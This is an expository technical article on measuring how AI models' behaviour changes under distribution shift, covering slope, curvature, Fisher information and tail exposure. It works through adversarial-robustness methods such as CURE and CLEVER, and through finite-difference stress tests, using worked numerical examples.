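# Small and large distribution shifts: measuring local sensitivity and tail exposure in AI models

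## Shifts, their size, and what counts as a change in behaviour

In machine learning, a distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model was tested on and the inputs it receives later. For example, a hospital builds a diagnostic model using its own patients, then sells it to a hospital whose patients are older. Or a company tests a chatbot on questions from California, then releases it worldwide. Test results are a reason to trust a model because, if new cases come from the same source as the test cases, the average result in testing is a good guide to the average result in use. After a shift, that reasoning no longer applies. The model may do as well as before, do a little worse, or behave in a way nobody saw in testing.

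Some researchers estimate how quickly a model's behaviour changes as conditions begin to move away from those it was tested in. Others start from possible harm and estimate how severe it could be under very rare inputs or very large shifts. The two kinds of estimate can give opposite impressions of the same model. Both need a behaviour to track, a starting point, and a way to express how far conditions have moved.

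### The behaviour and the starting point

A behaviour measure is a number computed from a model's outputs, such as its loss (a penalty for wrong answers), its refusal rate or its probability of giving a harmful answer. The reference distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs used in testing. The score on one input x is m(x), for example 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and M(P) is the average of m(x) over P.

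Comparisons between models can depend on what m includes. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a judge gave each answer one label from a list that included harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish. The choice of which labels counted as failures changed how many times worse one model looked than another. If a shift turned harmful answers into gibberish, a measure that counts only harmful answers would improve, while one that counts both would stay the same.

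Perturbing an input means replacing x with a nearby x′, and the change in behaviour is m(x′) − m(x). A distribution shift replaces P with a new distribution Q, and the change is

M(Q) − M(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] m(x).

In that sum, the frequencies of the inputs change, but the inputs themselves need not. So a model can be steady under every small perturbation and still do much worse after a shift, because the shift brings more of the inputs it was already failing on. Some changes are both perturbations and shifts. For example, adding a typo to every prompt perturbs each input and thereby shifts the distribution. The formula assumes that m(x) stays fixed, which is no longer true when the correct answers or an agent's surroundings change.

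### Four kinds of shift

The mildest kind of shift changes only the mix of familiar inputs. If P combines groups of inputs in proportions α₁, α₂ and so on, the new distribution combines the same groups in different proportions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift. Suppose fraud reports rise from 5% to 40% of the messages a bank's assistant receives in the week after a data breach. Each report looks like the old ones, but mistakes on fraud reports now count eight times as much towards the assistant's overall error rate.

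Real traffic rarely changes so cleanly. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot queries, by date, user group and region. They fine-tuned small language models on one slice and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons against the same base model fine-tuned on data that included prompts from the slice being tested, and 88% when the slices were different user groups. These loss rates are relative and give little information about absolute quality. Two equally good models would each lose half the time or less, depending on how often they tied, so the baseline for the 73% is about 50%.

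A second kind of shift, usually called concept shift, changes the relation between an input and its correct answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a moved threshold. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, a patient with the same reading as last week can now belong in the other class. The inputs have not changed, so any distance between the old and new inputs is zero. In the extreme case, the two labels in a yes-or-no task swap, and a classifier that was perfect gets every input wrong, although the input distance is still zero.

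A shift can also introduce inputs outside the support of the old distribution, which is the set of inputs with non-zero probability. (For continuous inputs, where single points have probability zero, a point is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.) In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The book calls this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the labelling rule does not. A changed mix of the old inputs can also be covariate shift, but a tester can correct for that by reweighting old results. Reweighting doesn't work for the cartoons because the old results include only photographs.

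Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a further difficulty with measuring concept shift, which involves comparing the old and new distributions of correct answers at each input. If an input had zero probability under the old distribution, the old data don't determine its old answers, so the average difference over the new inputs can take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair new inputs with nearby old ones and compare answers across each pair. This gives a definite number, but where correct answers vary between neighbouring inputs, it can be above zero even if the labelling rule never changed.

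The last kind of shift concerns agents, which are models that act through tools or commands. The environment changes so that the same actions have different effects. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept each task's instruction and grading fixed but altered the computer system around it, for instance by making a folder read-only when a successful agent had relied on writing to it. Their changes affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it may do, or how the environment responds. On one of three task sets, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. This drop does not estimate the effect of an ordinary software update, because they chose changes that broke a strategy known to work.

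Changes can also happen partway through a task. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, silently switched which group of tools was reliable during a session. Some models had settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) used a grid puzzle whose rules can change mid-episode. Model rankings differed between regimes, and the best model under fixed rules was not reliably the best under others. In all of these cases, the agent's opening instruction can be identical to the one used in testing. The agent encounters the shift through its own actions, so it is affected by the read-only folder only if it tries to write there.

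### How far is a small shift?

For a single input, the usual distance is a norm of the difference x′ − x. Classic work on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a network gets them wrong, keeps this norm below some small ε. But which of two changes counts as larger can depend on the norm. In an image of a million pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a maximum norm (the largest single change) of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 10. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 under both norms.

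Text has no pixels to compare, so researchers often use embeddings, which represent each prompt as a vector. Seegmiller and Preum used several embedding-based measures, including MAUVE, which falls towards 0 as two collections of text become less similar. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different regions.

For whole distributions, Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, reviewed ten distances and warned that the choice can alter both how fast one distribution appears to approach another and whether it appears to do so at all. Four measures of shift size are enough here:

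- Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event, or half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)|. It runs from 0 to 1. If m(x) lies between 0 and 1, its average cannot change by more than the total variation. (Some authors leave out the half and get figures twice as large.)
- KL divergence is the average log ratio of new to old probabilities, taken under the new distribution: Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to inputs outside P's support.
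- The largest probability ratio is the maximum of Q(x)/P(x). No event can become more than that many times as likely. Its logarithm is never below the KL divergence, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn P into Q, given some distance between inputs. If m changes by at most L per unit of that distance, its average changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

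Now take a chatbot that fails every time on one type of request and never on anything else. In testing, that type made up 1 request in 1,000,000. After a change in its users it makes up 1 in 100, and all other requests shrink in proportion. Total variation is 0.01 − 0.000001, or about 0.01. For KL divergence,

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

Although both look small, the failing type has become 10,000 times as common, and failures have risen from 1 to 10,000 per million requests.

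For comparison, a request type could rise from 30% to 31% of traffic, again with all failures in that type. In the table, d is the distance between the failing type and every other input.

| Measure of the shift | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 30% to 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.082 | 0.00024 |
| Largest probability ratio | 10,000 | 1.03 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.01 × d | 0.01 × d |
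| Growth in failures | 10,000 times | 1.03 times |

Total variation and Wasserstein distance do not distinguish these two shifts. KL divergence does, but it averages the log ratio, which is 9.2 on 1% of the new traffic and very slightly negative on the other 99%, so the 99% dilutes the large value. Averaging under the old distribution instead lowers the divergence to 0.010 nats. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) explains more generally that KL divergence is only the mean of the log ratio, while a bound on rare-event probabilities requires control of all the log ratio's moments, its large values included.

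Total variation still correctly bounds the increase in the failure rate at about one percentage point. Whether that is small depends on volume, because the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability. At ten million queries a day, the chatbot goes from 10 expected failures to about 100,000.

The factor of 10,000 also depends on the behaviour measure. Suppose the chatbot gives a trivially bad answer to 1% of its other requests, and the tester counts those as failures too. The same shift then only doubles the total failure rate, from about 1% to about 2%. Testers concerned about a rare and serious failure should therefore count it separately.

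Birrell and colleagues point out that a finite bound on the largest ratio rules out any new distribution whose tails fade more slowly than the old one's, and those may be the shifts most worth worrying about. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives two examples in which Wasserstein distance is much larger or much smaller than total variation. In the first, one hundredth of the probability moves from 0 to 100, so total variation is 0.01 and Wasserstein distance is 1. In the second, a very fine ripple is added to a flat distribution. Wasserstein distance is then close to zero, because no probability moves far, while total variation stays at about 0.32.

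### Slope, bend and tail on one curve

A graph of a behaviour measure against shift size shows the three central quantities of this subject. First-order sensitivity is the slope of the curve at zero shift, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. For a single input, both are derivatives with respect to that input. Together they give a local expansion, which predicts behaviour after a shift using only information from the starting point. Tail exposure is how much the measure can worsen, anywhere on the graph, because of rare inputs or large shifts.

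*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) provides a useful curve of loss against shift size. A model predicts whether a patient is sick from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and, if so, the result. Half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, so the order itself is evidence of sickness. The shift is a change in testing policy that adds δ to every patient's log-odds of being tested. The measure of behaviour is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a model that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

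With these settings, the loss at the start is 0.54, the slope is −0.026 and the curvature is 0.082, so the local expansion is 0.54 − 0.026δ + 0.041δ².

| δ | Patients tested | Actual loss | Predicted from slope | Predicted from slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
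| 2 | 84% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The model performs better when doctors test slightly more patients, but worse when they test many more. A prediction based only on the slope would show steady improvement, and would be wrong about the direction of change by the time doctors test 69% of patients. Including curvature corrects this error, but the prediction then overshoots at both ends of the range of testing rates.

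Tail exposure depends on which shifts we allow. If δ stays between −2 and 2, the worst loss is 0.69, no better than answering fifty-fifty. If testing can fall to zero, the worst loss is 0.81. If the testing policy can treat sick and healthy patients separately, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, and the loss reaches about 1.20. Thams and colleagues call that last policy implausible. Large shifts usually raise this problem, because someone has to decide which ones to allow. The slope and curvature in the table don't depend on that decision.

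Rare inputs create tail exposure even when the distribution doesn't shift. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often answers orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. A failure with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of turning up in a test of 1,000 queries, but the expected number of failures in ten million queries from the same distribution is ten.

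### Average and worst case

Shifts of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Thams and colleagues took an image classifier with 91.2% accuracy and searched for the most damaging shift of a fixed size in the attributes of the people pictured. A typical shift found by this search cut accuracy to 87.4%, lower than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. Testing random shifts therefore gives an estimate of the usual effect but can miss more harmful cases.

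The same contrast has two standard formulas for single inputs. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of general corruptions such as blur and noise. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines adversarial risk as the average over inputs of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation δ of each input x can cause, E[max ℓ(h(x + δ), y)], where h is the model, y the correct answer and ℓ the loss. Thams and colleagues instead use the worst case over distributions, which is the highest average loss under any admitted distribution.

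Measuring only the worst case over inputs can completely hide a change in the average failure rate. In the one-in-a-million example, the worst input is certain to fail both before and after the shift, so the worst case stays the same while the average failure rate increases by a factor of 10,000.

Training against worst cases tends to lower ordinary accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the average-case approach as "accurate, yet brittle" and the worst-case one as "robust, yet conservative", and proposes requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Worst-case robustness is also hard to measure. According to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), computing it exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test point. Average-case tests take far less computation, and the same paper argues that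 a model which still makes errors under random corruption will not be robust in the worst case either. The converse does not hold, because a model that classifies a thousand noisy copies of an image correctly may still fail on the one copy that an attacker would choose.

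## First-order and curvature sensitivity at a single input

An input to a model is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or the coordinates of a prompt's embedding. A perturbation moves the input x by a distance r in a direction u, where u has Euclidean length 1. If the behaviour measure m is smooth near x, then for small r

m(x + ru) ≈ m(x) + r g·u + ½r² uᵀHu.

The gradient g lists the slope of m along each coordinate, ∂m/∂xᵢ. The Hessian H is the d by d matrix of second derivatives, ∂²m/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which give the rate at which each slope changes as x moves along each coordinate. Halving the step length r halves the slope term but quarters the curvature term. The slope term is therefore larger for short enough steps, unless the slope is zero in the direction of the step.

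### The worst step and a random step

Suppose that a higher m is worse, as with loss. If only the slope mattered, the most harmful direction would be along the gradient, and a step of length r would raise m by r‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. H has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the second derivative of m along it. If only the curvature mattered, the most harmful direction would be an eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ, and a step of length r along it would change m by ½r²λ. The predicted change from both terms is at most r‖g‖ + ½r²λ, and it reaches this bound only if the gradient is parallel to that eigenvector.

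Random noise behaves differently. Suppose it adds to each coordinate an independent error that is symmetric around zero and has variance σ². Upward and downward errors are equally likely, so the slope term averages to zero. Products of errors in different coordinates also average to zero, which leaves only the squared errors. The mean change is

½σ² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_dd) = ½σ² tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries and also the sum of the eigenvalues.

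If the response is linear, the mean change in m is zero, but each noisy copy still typically raises or lowers m by about σ‖g‖. A random step of length r has σ of about r/√d in each coordinate, so it typically changes m by about 1/√d as much as the worst step of the same length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and this fraction is about 1/388.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a matching result for the distance to a wrong answer. If the boundaries between classes are flat enough, random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of k dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/k), which is only 10 when k is 1% of d. An attacker who controls a small share of the directions can therefore change the answer with a much smaller perturbation than random noise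 would need.

The trace can also miss curvature, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. The function 50x₁² − 50x₂² has eigenvalues of 100 and −100, so its trace is zero and symmetric noise leaves its average unchanged, but a step of 0.1 along x₁ raises it by 0.5. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns of the same cancellation in the Hessian of the loss with respect to a network's weights. It uses the squares of the diagonal entries instead, so that positive and negative values can't offset each other. This detects the curvature of 50x₁² − 50x₂² but not of 100x₁x₂, which is the same surface rotated by 45 degrees, because the Hessian of 100x₁x₂ has only zeros on its diagonal.

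### Where slope and curvature trade places

The function f = 5x₁ + 50x₂² separates first-order sensitivity from curvature. At the origin, its gradient is (5, 0), and the only non-zero entry in its Hessian is 100, for x₂. A tester who measured only the gradient would conclude that x₂ has no effect.

| Step length r | Change along x₁ (5r) | Change along x₂ (50r²) | Worst direction | Average over random directions |
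|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 50.1 | 25 |

The largest effects along the two axes are equal at r = 2‖g‖/λ, which is 0.1 here. Up to r = 0.05, the worst step lies exactly along x₁. Beyond that it turns towards x₂, and at r = 0.1 it points 60 degrees away from the x₁ axis and has a larger effect than a step along either axis. The upper bound r‖g‖ + ½r²λ is 1 at that distance, but the actual worst change is only 0.625 because the gradient and the curved direction are perpendicular.

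If x₁ and x₂ were two ways of altering a prompt's embedding, their ranking by importance at r = 0.01 would be reversed at r = 1. The local expansion predicts this reversal correctly here because f is exactly quadratic. Most models' responses are not quadratic, and the gradient and Hessian at one point are not enough to determine how far from that point the approximation holds.

### Fisher information

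Some behaviour measures have no slope in any direction at the starting point. An important one compares a model's output probabilities before and after a perturbation. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y on input x. The KL divergence between the outputs at x and at x + s, averaged under the original probabilities, is

Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|x) / p(y|x + s)].

We now consider a shift in the outputs caused by a step s in one input. To first order in s, the KL divergence is −s·Σ p(y|x) ∇ln p(y|x), which equals −s·∇Σ p(y|x). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has zero gradient. The first-order term must also be zero because KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, which makes s = 0 a minimum.

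Sensitivity therefore begins at second order:

KL ≈ ½ sᵀFs, with F = Σ p(y|x) ∇ln p(y|x) ∇ln p(y|x)ᵀ.

The Fisher information matrix F is the Hessian of the KL divergence at x. The second-order approximation to the divergence is ½r² times F's largest eigenvalue for the worst step of length r, and ½σ² tr(F) on average for zero-mean random noise with covariance σ²I. F contains only first derivatives of the model's log probabilities, so if these are all zero at x, F is zero too, however sharply the probabilities curve nearby.

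Suppose a model has two possible answers, its input has one coordinate, and the probability of the harmful answer is 0.2 and rises by 0.4 per unit. Then F = 0.4²/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1, and a step of 0.1 should produce a divergence of 0.005 nats. If the probability rises linearly to 0.24, the exact divergence is 0.0046 nats. Halving the step cuts the divergence to about a quarter but only halves the rise in harmful answers. The first-order term is missing because of how KL divergence is defined, so its absence does not mean that harmful behaviour changes slowly.

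In their June 2026 preprint *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues proposed using the largest eigenvalue of F as a robustness metric that requires no choice of attack. They averaged the eigenvalue and its reciprocal over 500 images. A steadier model has a lower average eigenvalue and a higher average reciprocal. For comparison, they ran two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps up the slope of the loss while keeping the change to every pixel within a set limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a small perturbation that changes the answer. The table shows results for four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

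| Model | Mean largest eigenvalue | Mean reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 55% | 95% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 125 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14% | 56% |

Both versions of the metric agree with CW about the most and least robust of the four models. The mean eigenvalue ranks ViT-B-16 as more robust than ResNet18, though both attacks succeed more often against ViT-B-16. The mean reciprocal ranks that pair correctly, but a few inputs with eigenvalues close to zero can dominate it. For VGG16, the reciprocal of the mean eigenvalue is about 11, while the mean of the reciprocals is nearly 100,000. Four models are very few for judging a ranking. The preprint's theoretical ranking, derived from the largest possible slopes of each network's layers, placed VGG16 below ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, but VGG16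 came out as the most robust.

A before-and-after comparison is more informative because it holds the architecture fixed. Training ResNet18 against CW reduced its mean eigenvalue from 2.38 to 0.82 and CW's success rate from 94% to 30%, but PGD still succeeded 87% of the time. The drop in eigenvalue matched the improvement against CW but would have been a poor guide to robustness against PGD.

The metric is less reliable for comparisons across datasets. ResNet18's mean eigenvalue was 5.95 on a set of medical scans and 1.11 on the photographs in ImageNet, yet the CW attack succeeded on 37% of the scans and 95% of the photographs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric mixes properties of the data with properties of the model, covers only classification, and still requires heavy computation for language models with billions of parameters.

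The largest eigenvalue of F is hard to estimate for the same reason that random noise is a weak attack. F has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are answers, so with ten classes and 150,528 inputs, nearly every direction has almost no effect. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and ten classes, Zhang and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions and underestimated the eigenvalue by 99.8%. Searching a ten-by-ten matrix with the same largest eigenvalue cut the error to 14%, but this method requires access to the model's gradients. When they used only output probabilities, their figure for the medical scans was 0.0056 instead of 5.95.

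Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language*, computed the largest eigenvalue of F with respect to sentence embeddings. They replaced 10 to 20% of the words in each text with near neighbours and counted how often a classifier's answer flipped. Across three datasets and three types of classifier, the eigenvalue's correlation with the flip rate ranged from 0.21 to 0.38, so it explained at most about 14% of the variation. The eigenvalue was better at identifying extremes. On restaurant and business reviews, about 85% of substitutions flipped the answer for the texts with the highest eigenvalues, compared with about 10% for those with the lowest.

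A low eigenvalue wasn't always desirable, though. In one negative film review, Datta and colleagues replaced "worst" with "best" and "poorly" with "brilliantly", and the classifier still labelled it negative. They count this as robustness, but a reader would want the label to change.

### The shortest failing step, and training against curvature

A tester may know how much worsening would count as a failure and want the shortest step that causes it. Let c be the rise in m that takes the input to failure. With no curvature the answer is c/‖g‖. With curvature, no step of length r can raise the quadratic approximation by more than r‖g‖ + ½r²λ, and setting this equal to c gives a lower limit on r:

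r ≥ (‖g‖/λ) × [√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1].

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) derives both this lower limit and an upper one. The upper limit replaces ‖g‖ with the size of the gradient's component along the most curved direction. Suppose ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and that component is 0.5. Without curvature, the shortest failing step has length 1. With λ = 10 its length is between 0.36 and 0.40, and with λ = 100 between 0.13 and 0.14. The gradient at the starting point is the same in all three cases, but the shortest failing step is about seven times shorter with λ = 100 than without curvature.

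The limits are equal when the gradient points exactly along the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning (further training on adversarial examples). Two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. In these networks, then, the gradient often points reasonably well towards high curvature, unlike in the example with x₁ and x₂.

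Even when the curvature is known, ignoring the slope can understate how much the loss will rise. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a robustness certificate (a claimed limit on how much the loss can rise) based on the flatness of a network's last layer. The certificate's formula left out the slope on the grounds that training had reached a minimum of the average loss, but individual examples can still have nonzero slopes at such a minimum. In Opazo's counterexample, the formula understated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210.

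If high curvature brings failure closer, training a network to have lower curvature should make it more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first found that adversarial fine-tuning sharply reduced the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. To test whether lower curvature caused the added robustness or was a by-product, they trained without adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly, a method they call CURE.

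Computing all 3,072 eigenvalues for each CIFAR-10 image would be far too slow. CURE instead takes one step of length h from the input, in a direction given by the signs of the gradient's entries, and penalises the squared change in the gradient. The finite step matters because many networks use ReLU units, which make their scores piecewise linear in the input. The exact Hessian of those scores is zero almost everywhere, but a finite step can capture the change in slope from one piece to the next.

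They fine-tuned each network with this penalty for 20 passes through the data. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and on images altered by 20 steps of PGD, with each pixel changing by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
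| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

An increase from 0% to 36% or 41% is good evidence that curvature is part of the cause. Curvature is probably not the whole cause, since adversarial training did better by 4 to 7 percentage points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings could explain the gap. The penalty also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 11 percentage points on both networks.

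Lower curvature also makes simple tests more trustworthy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a single step along the signs of the gradient with 20 steps of PGD, this time with a pixel limit of 4. The original network kept 38% accuracy under the single step but only 0.2% under PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61% and 57%. A tester who relied on the slope at the starting point would have badly overestimated the original network's robustness.

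These accuracies are eight years old and predate AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks from 2020. The figures of 36% and 41% are upper limits on the networks' true robustness, because an attack can only show that a failure exists. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reduces input curvature to stabilise attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an answer. Penalising curvature explicitly took much more computation there than an indirect method that adjusted learning rates. This work extends the use of curvature penalties but does not update CURE's results, because stable attributions are not the same as correct classifications.

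### When the measured slope is close to zero

A small gradient can mean that a model is stable, or it can be a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't help find them. The dispute over CLEVER, a robustness score, shows how hard it can be to tell these two cases apart.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, started from a sound guarantee about a classifier's lead, the gap between the score of its top class and that of a rival. If the lead is 2 and its slope is never steeper than 4 within a certain radius of the input, no step shorter than 0.5 within that radius can change the answer. The steepest slope is hard to find, so their method, CLEVER, estimates it. CLEVER samples 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the input and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse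 Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to those 500 maxima and takes the estimated upper end as the steepest slope in the region.

CLEVER's score estimates a lower limit on the distance to failure, and the estimate can be too high. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, 15 to 25% of images had a score greater than the length of a perturbation that CW had found to cause failure, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small. For two other ImageNet classifiers, the rate was at most 4%.

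Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that the score could also be wrong by a lot. A staircase function placed in front of a vulnerable network can round each pixel up to one of 255 levels while hardly changing the picture. The function is flat except at its jumps, so the slope at a randomly sampled point is almost surely zero, and CLEVER gives its highest possible robustness score. But an attacker who changes pixels by eight levels still changes the network's input by eight levels, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. The Hessian and the Fisher information matrix are also zero at those points, so adding curvature to the local expansion doesn't solve the problem.

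CLEVER assumes that slopes are finite, and a staircase function breaks that assumption at its jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced every jump with a very steep, narrow ramp. The slopes are then finite, but narrowing the ramps makes the chance of a sample landing on one as small as desired. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect by accident. For instance, a saturated unit's slope may be so small that the machine stores it as zero, and the user gets a good score with no warning.

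Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any staircase and can work around it. They applied the staircase when computing the output but treated it as a straight line when computing slopes. They tested this with 100 images on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, using two input transformations that mask gradients. With a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, masking did not inflate the average score, which was 0.36 without a transformation, 0.26 when they cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.28 with JPEG compression.

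This works well for the staircase but less well for the silent failures, because the user must know that something is masking the gradients and have a reasonable substitute for it. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that a user aware of the problem might get sensible estimates by removing the staircase.

The same reply gave a version of CLEVER that includes curvature. Its formula has the same form as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' lower limit, but it uses the largest curvature anywhere in the region instead of the curvature at x. With the true maximum, the formula would be a guarantee for the real network and not only for its quadratic approximation, but Weng and colleagues again had to estimate the maximum from samples. On a small network with smooth units, the second-order score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, and for only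 24% when the target was random.

Gradient masking can be unintentional or partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree, and cites work showing that adversarial training with single-step attacks can make a network's loss too curved for a straight line to approximate well. Such a network can resist the attack used in training but remain vulnerable to others.

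One way to check for masking is to run an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it finds failures that a gradient-based attack missed, the gradients were misleading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this check on the CURE-trained WideResNet. Its accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that uses only the model's outputs and 41.1% under PGD, a gradient-based attack, with 40 or 100 steps. PGD was therefore stronger overall, although the output-only attack found a more damaging perturbation on a few images.

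## Measuring sensitivity from finite changes: stress levels and prompts

Gradients and Hessians require a smooth response and access to the inside of the model. A tester who lacks either can still change some condition by a definite amount and measure the behaviour again. Let z be the setting of that condition, such as the number of typos per hundred words in a prompt, and let h be the size of the change. From measurements at z − h, z and z + h, the central differences are

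slope ≈ [m(z + h) − m(z − h)] / 2h,

curvature ≈ [m(z + h) − 2m(z) + m(z − h)] / h².

Suppose a model's error rate is 5% with no typos, 6% with two per hundred words and 10% with four. At two typos, the slope is 1.25 percentage points per typo and the curvature is 0.75 points per typo squared. Comparing two typos only with zero would give a slope of 0.5, and comparing two only with four would give 2, because curvature lowers the first estimate and raises the second. Using the measurements at both zero and four cancels this effect.

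Long steps make both formulas inaccurate, with errors that usually grow in proportion to h², while short steps amplify noise. If each error rate has an independent standard error of 1 percentage point, about what 600 prompts would give, the standard error is 0.35 for the slope and 0.61 for the curvature. The slope in this example is clearly positive, but the true curvature could easily be zero. Halving the step would double the slope's standard error and quadruple the curvature's. Using the same prompts at all three settings helps reduce the noise, because a prompt that is equally hard at every setting raises all three rates by the same amount, which cancels in both formulas.

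Finite steps also avoid one cause of gradient masking. On Goodfellow's staircase function, a step that crosses several stairs gives roughly the staircase's overall slope, though a step much shorter than one stair will usually still give zero.

### A deficit at three unemployment rates

In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), Taleb and Douady built a test of fragility on these three measurements. In their example, a government expects unemployment to average 9% over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment has typically varied by one percentage point, so Taleb and Douady also compute the deficit at 8%, where it is 75 billion, and at 10%, where it is 550 billion. A one-point fall in unemployment therefore saves 125 billion, while a one-point rise costs 350 billion. The average of the deficits at 8% and 10% is 312.5 billion, which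 is 112.5 billion more than the forecast.

Estimated by central differences, the budget balance has a slope of −237.5 billion per point and a curvature of −225 billion per point squared. The slope cancels when the two outer results are averaged, as it does under symmetric noise, so their average differs from the middle result by half the second difference, or −112.5 billion. The forecast is therefore too optimistic even if 9% turns out to be right on average. By Jensen's inequality, when a response is concave (bends downwards), the average outcome is lower than the outcome at the average input. For a behaviour measure such as loss, where higher is worse, an upward bend is the harmful one.

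The expected deficit is 312.5 billion only if unemployment rates of 8% and 10% are equally likely and no other rate is possible. If unemployment instead follows a normal distribution with the same average deviation of one point, and the quadratic curve through the three results holds everywhere, the expected deficit is about 377 billion. The original forecast is too low in both cases, but the size of the error depends on how often larger deviations occur, which can't be determined from the three measurements.

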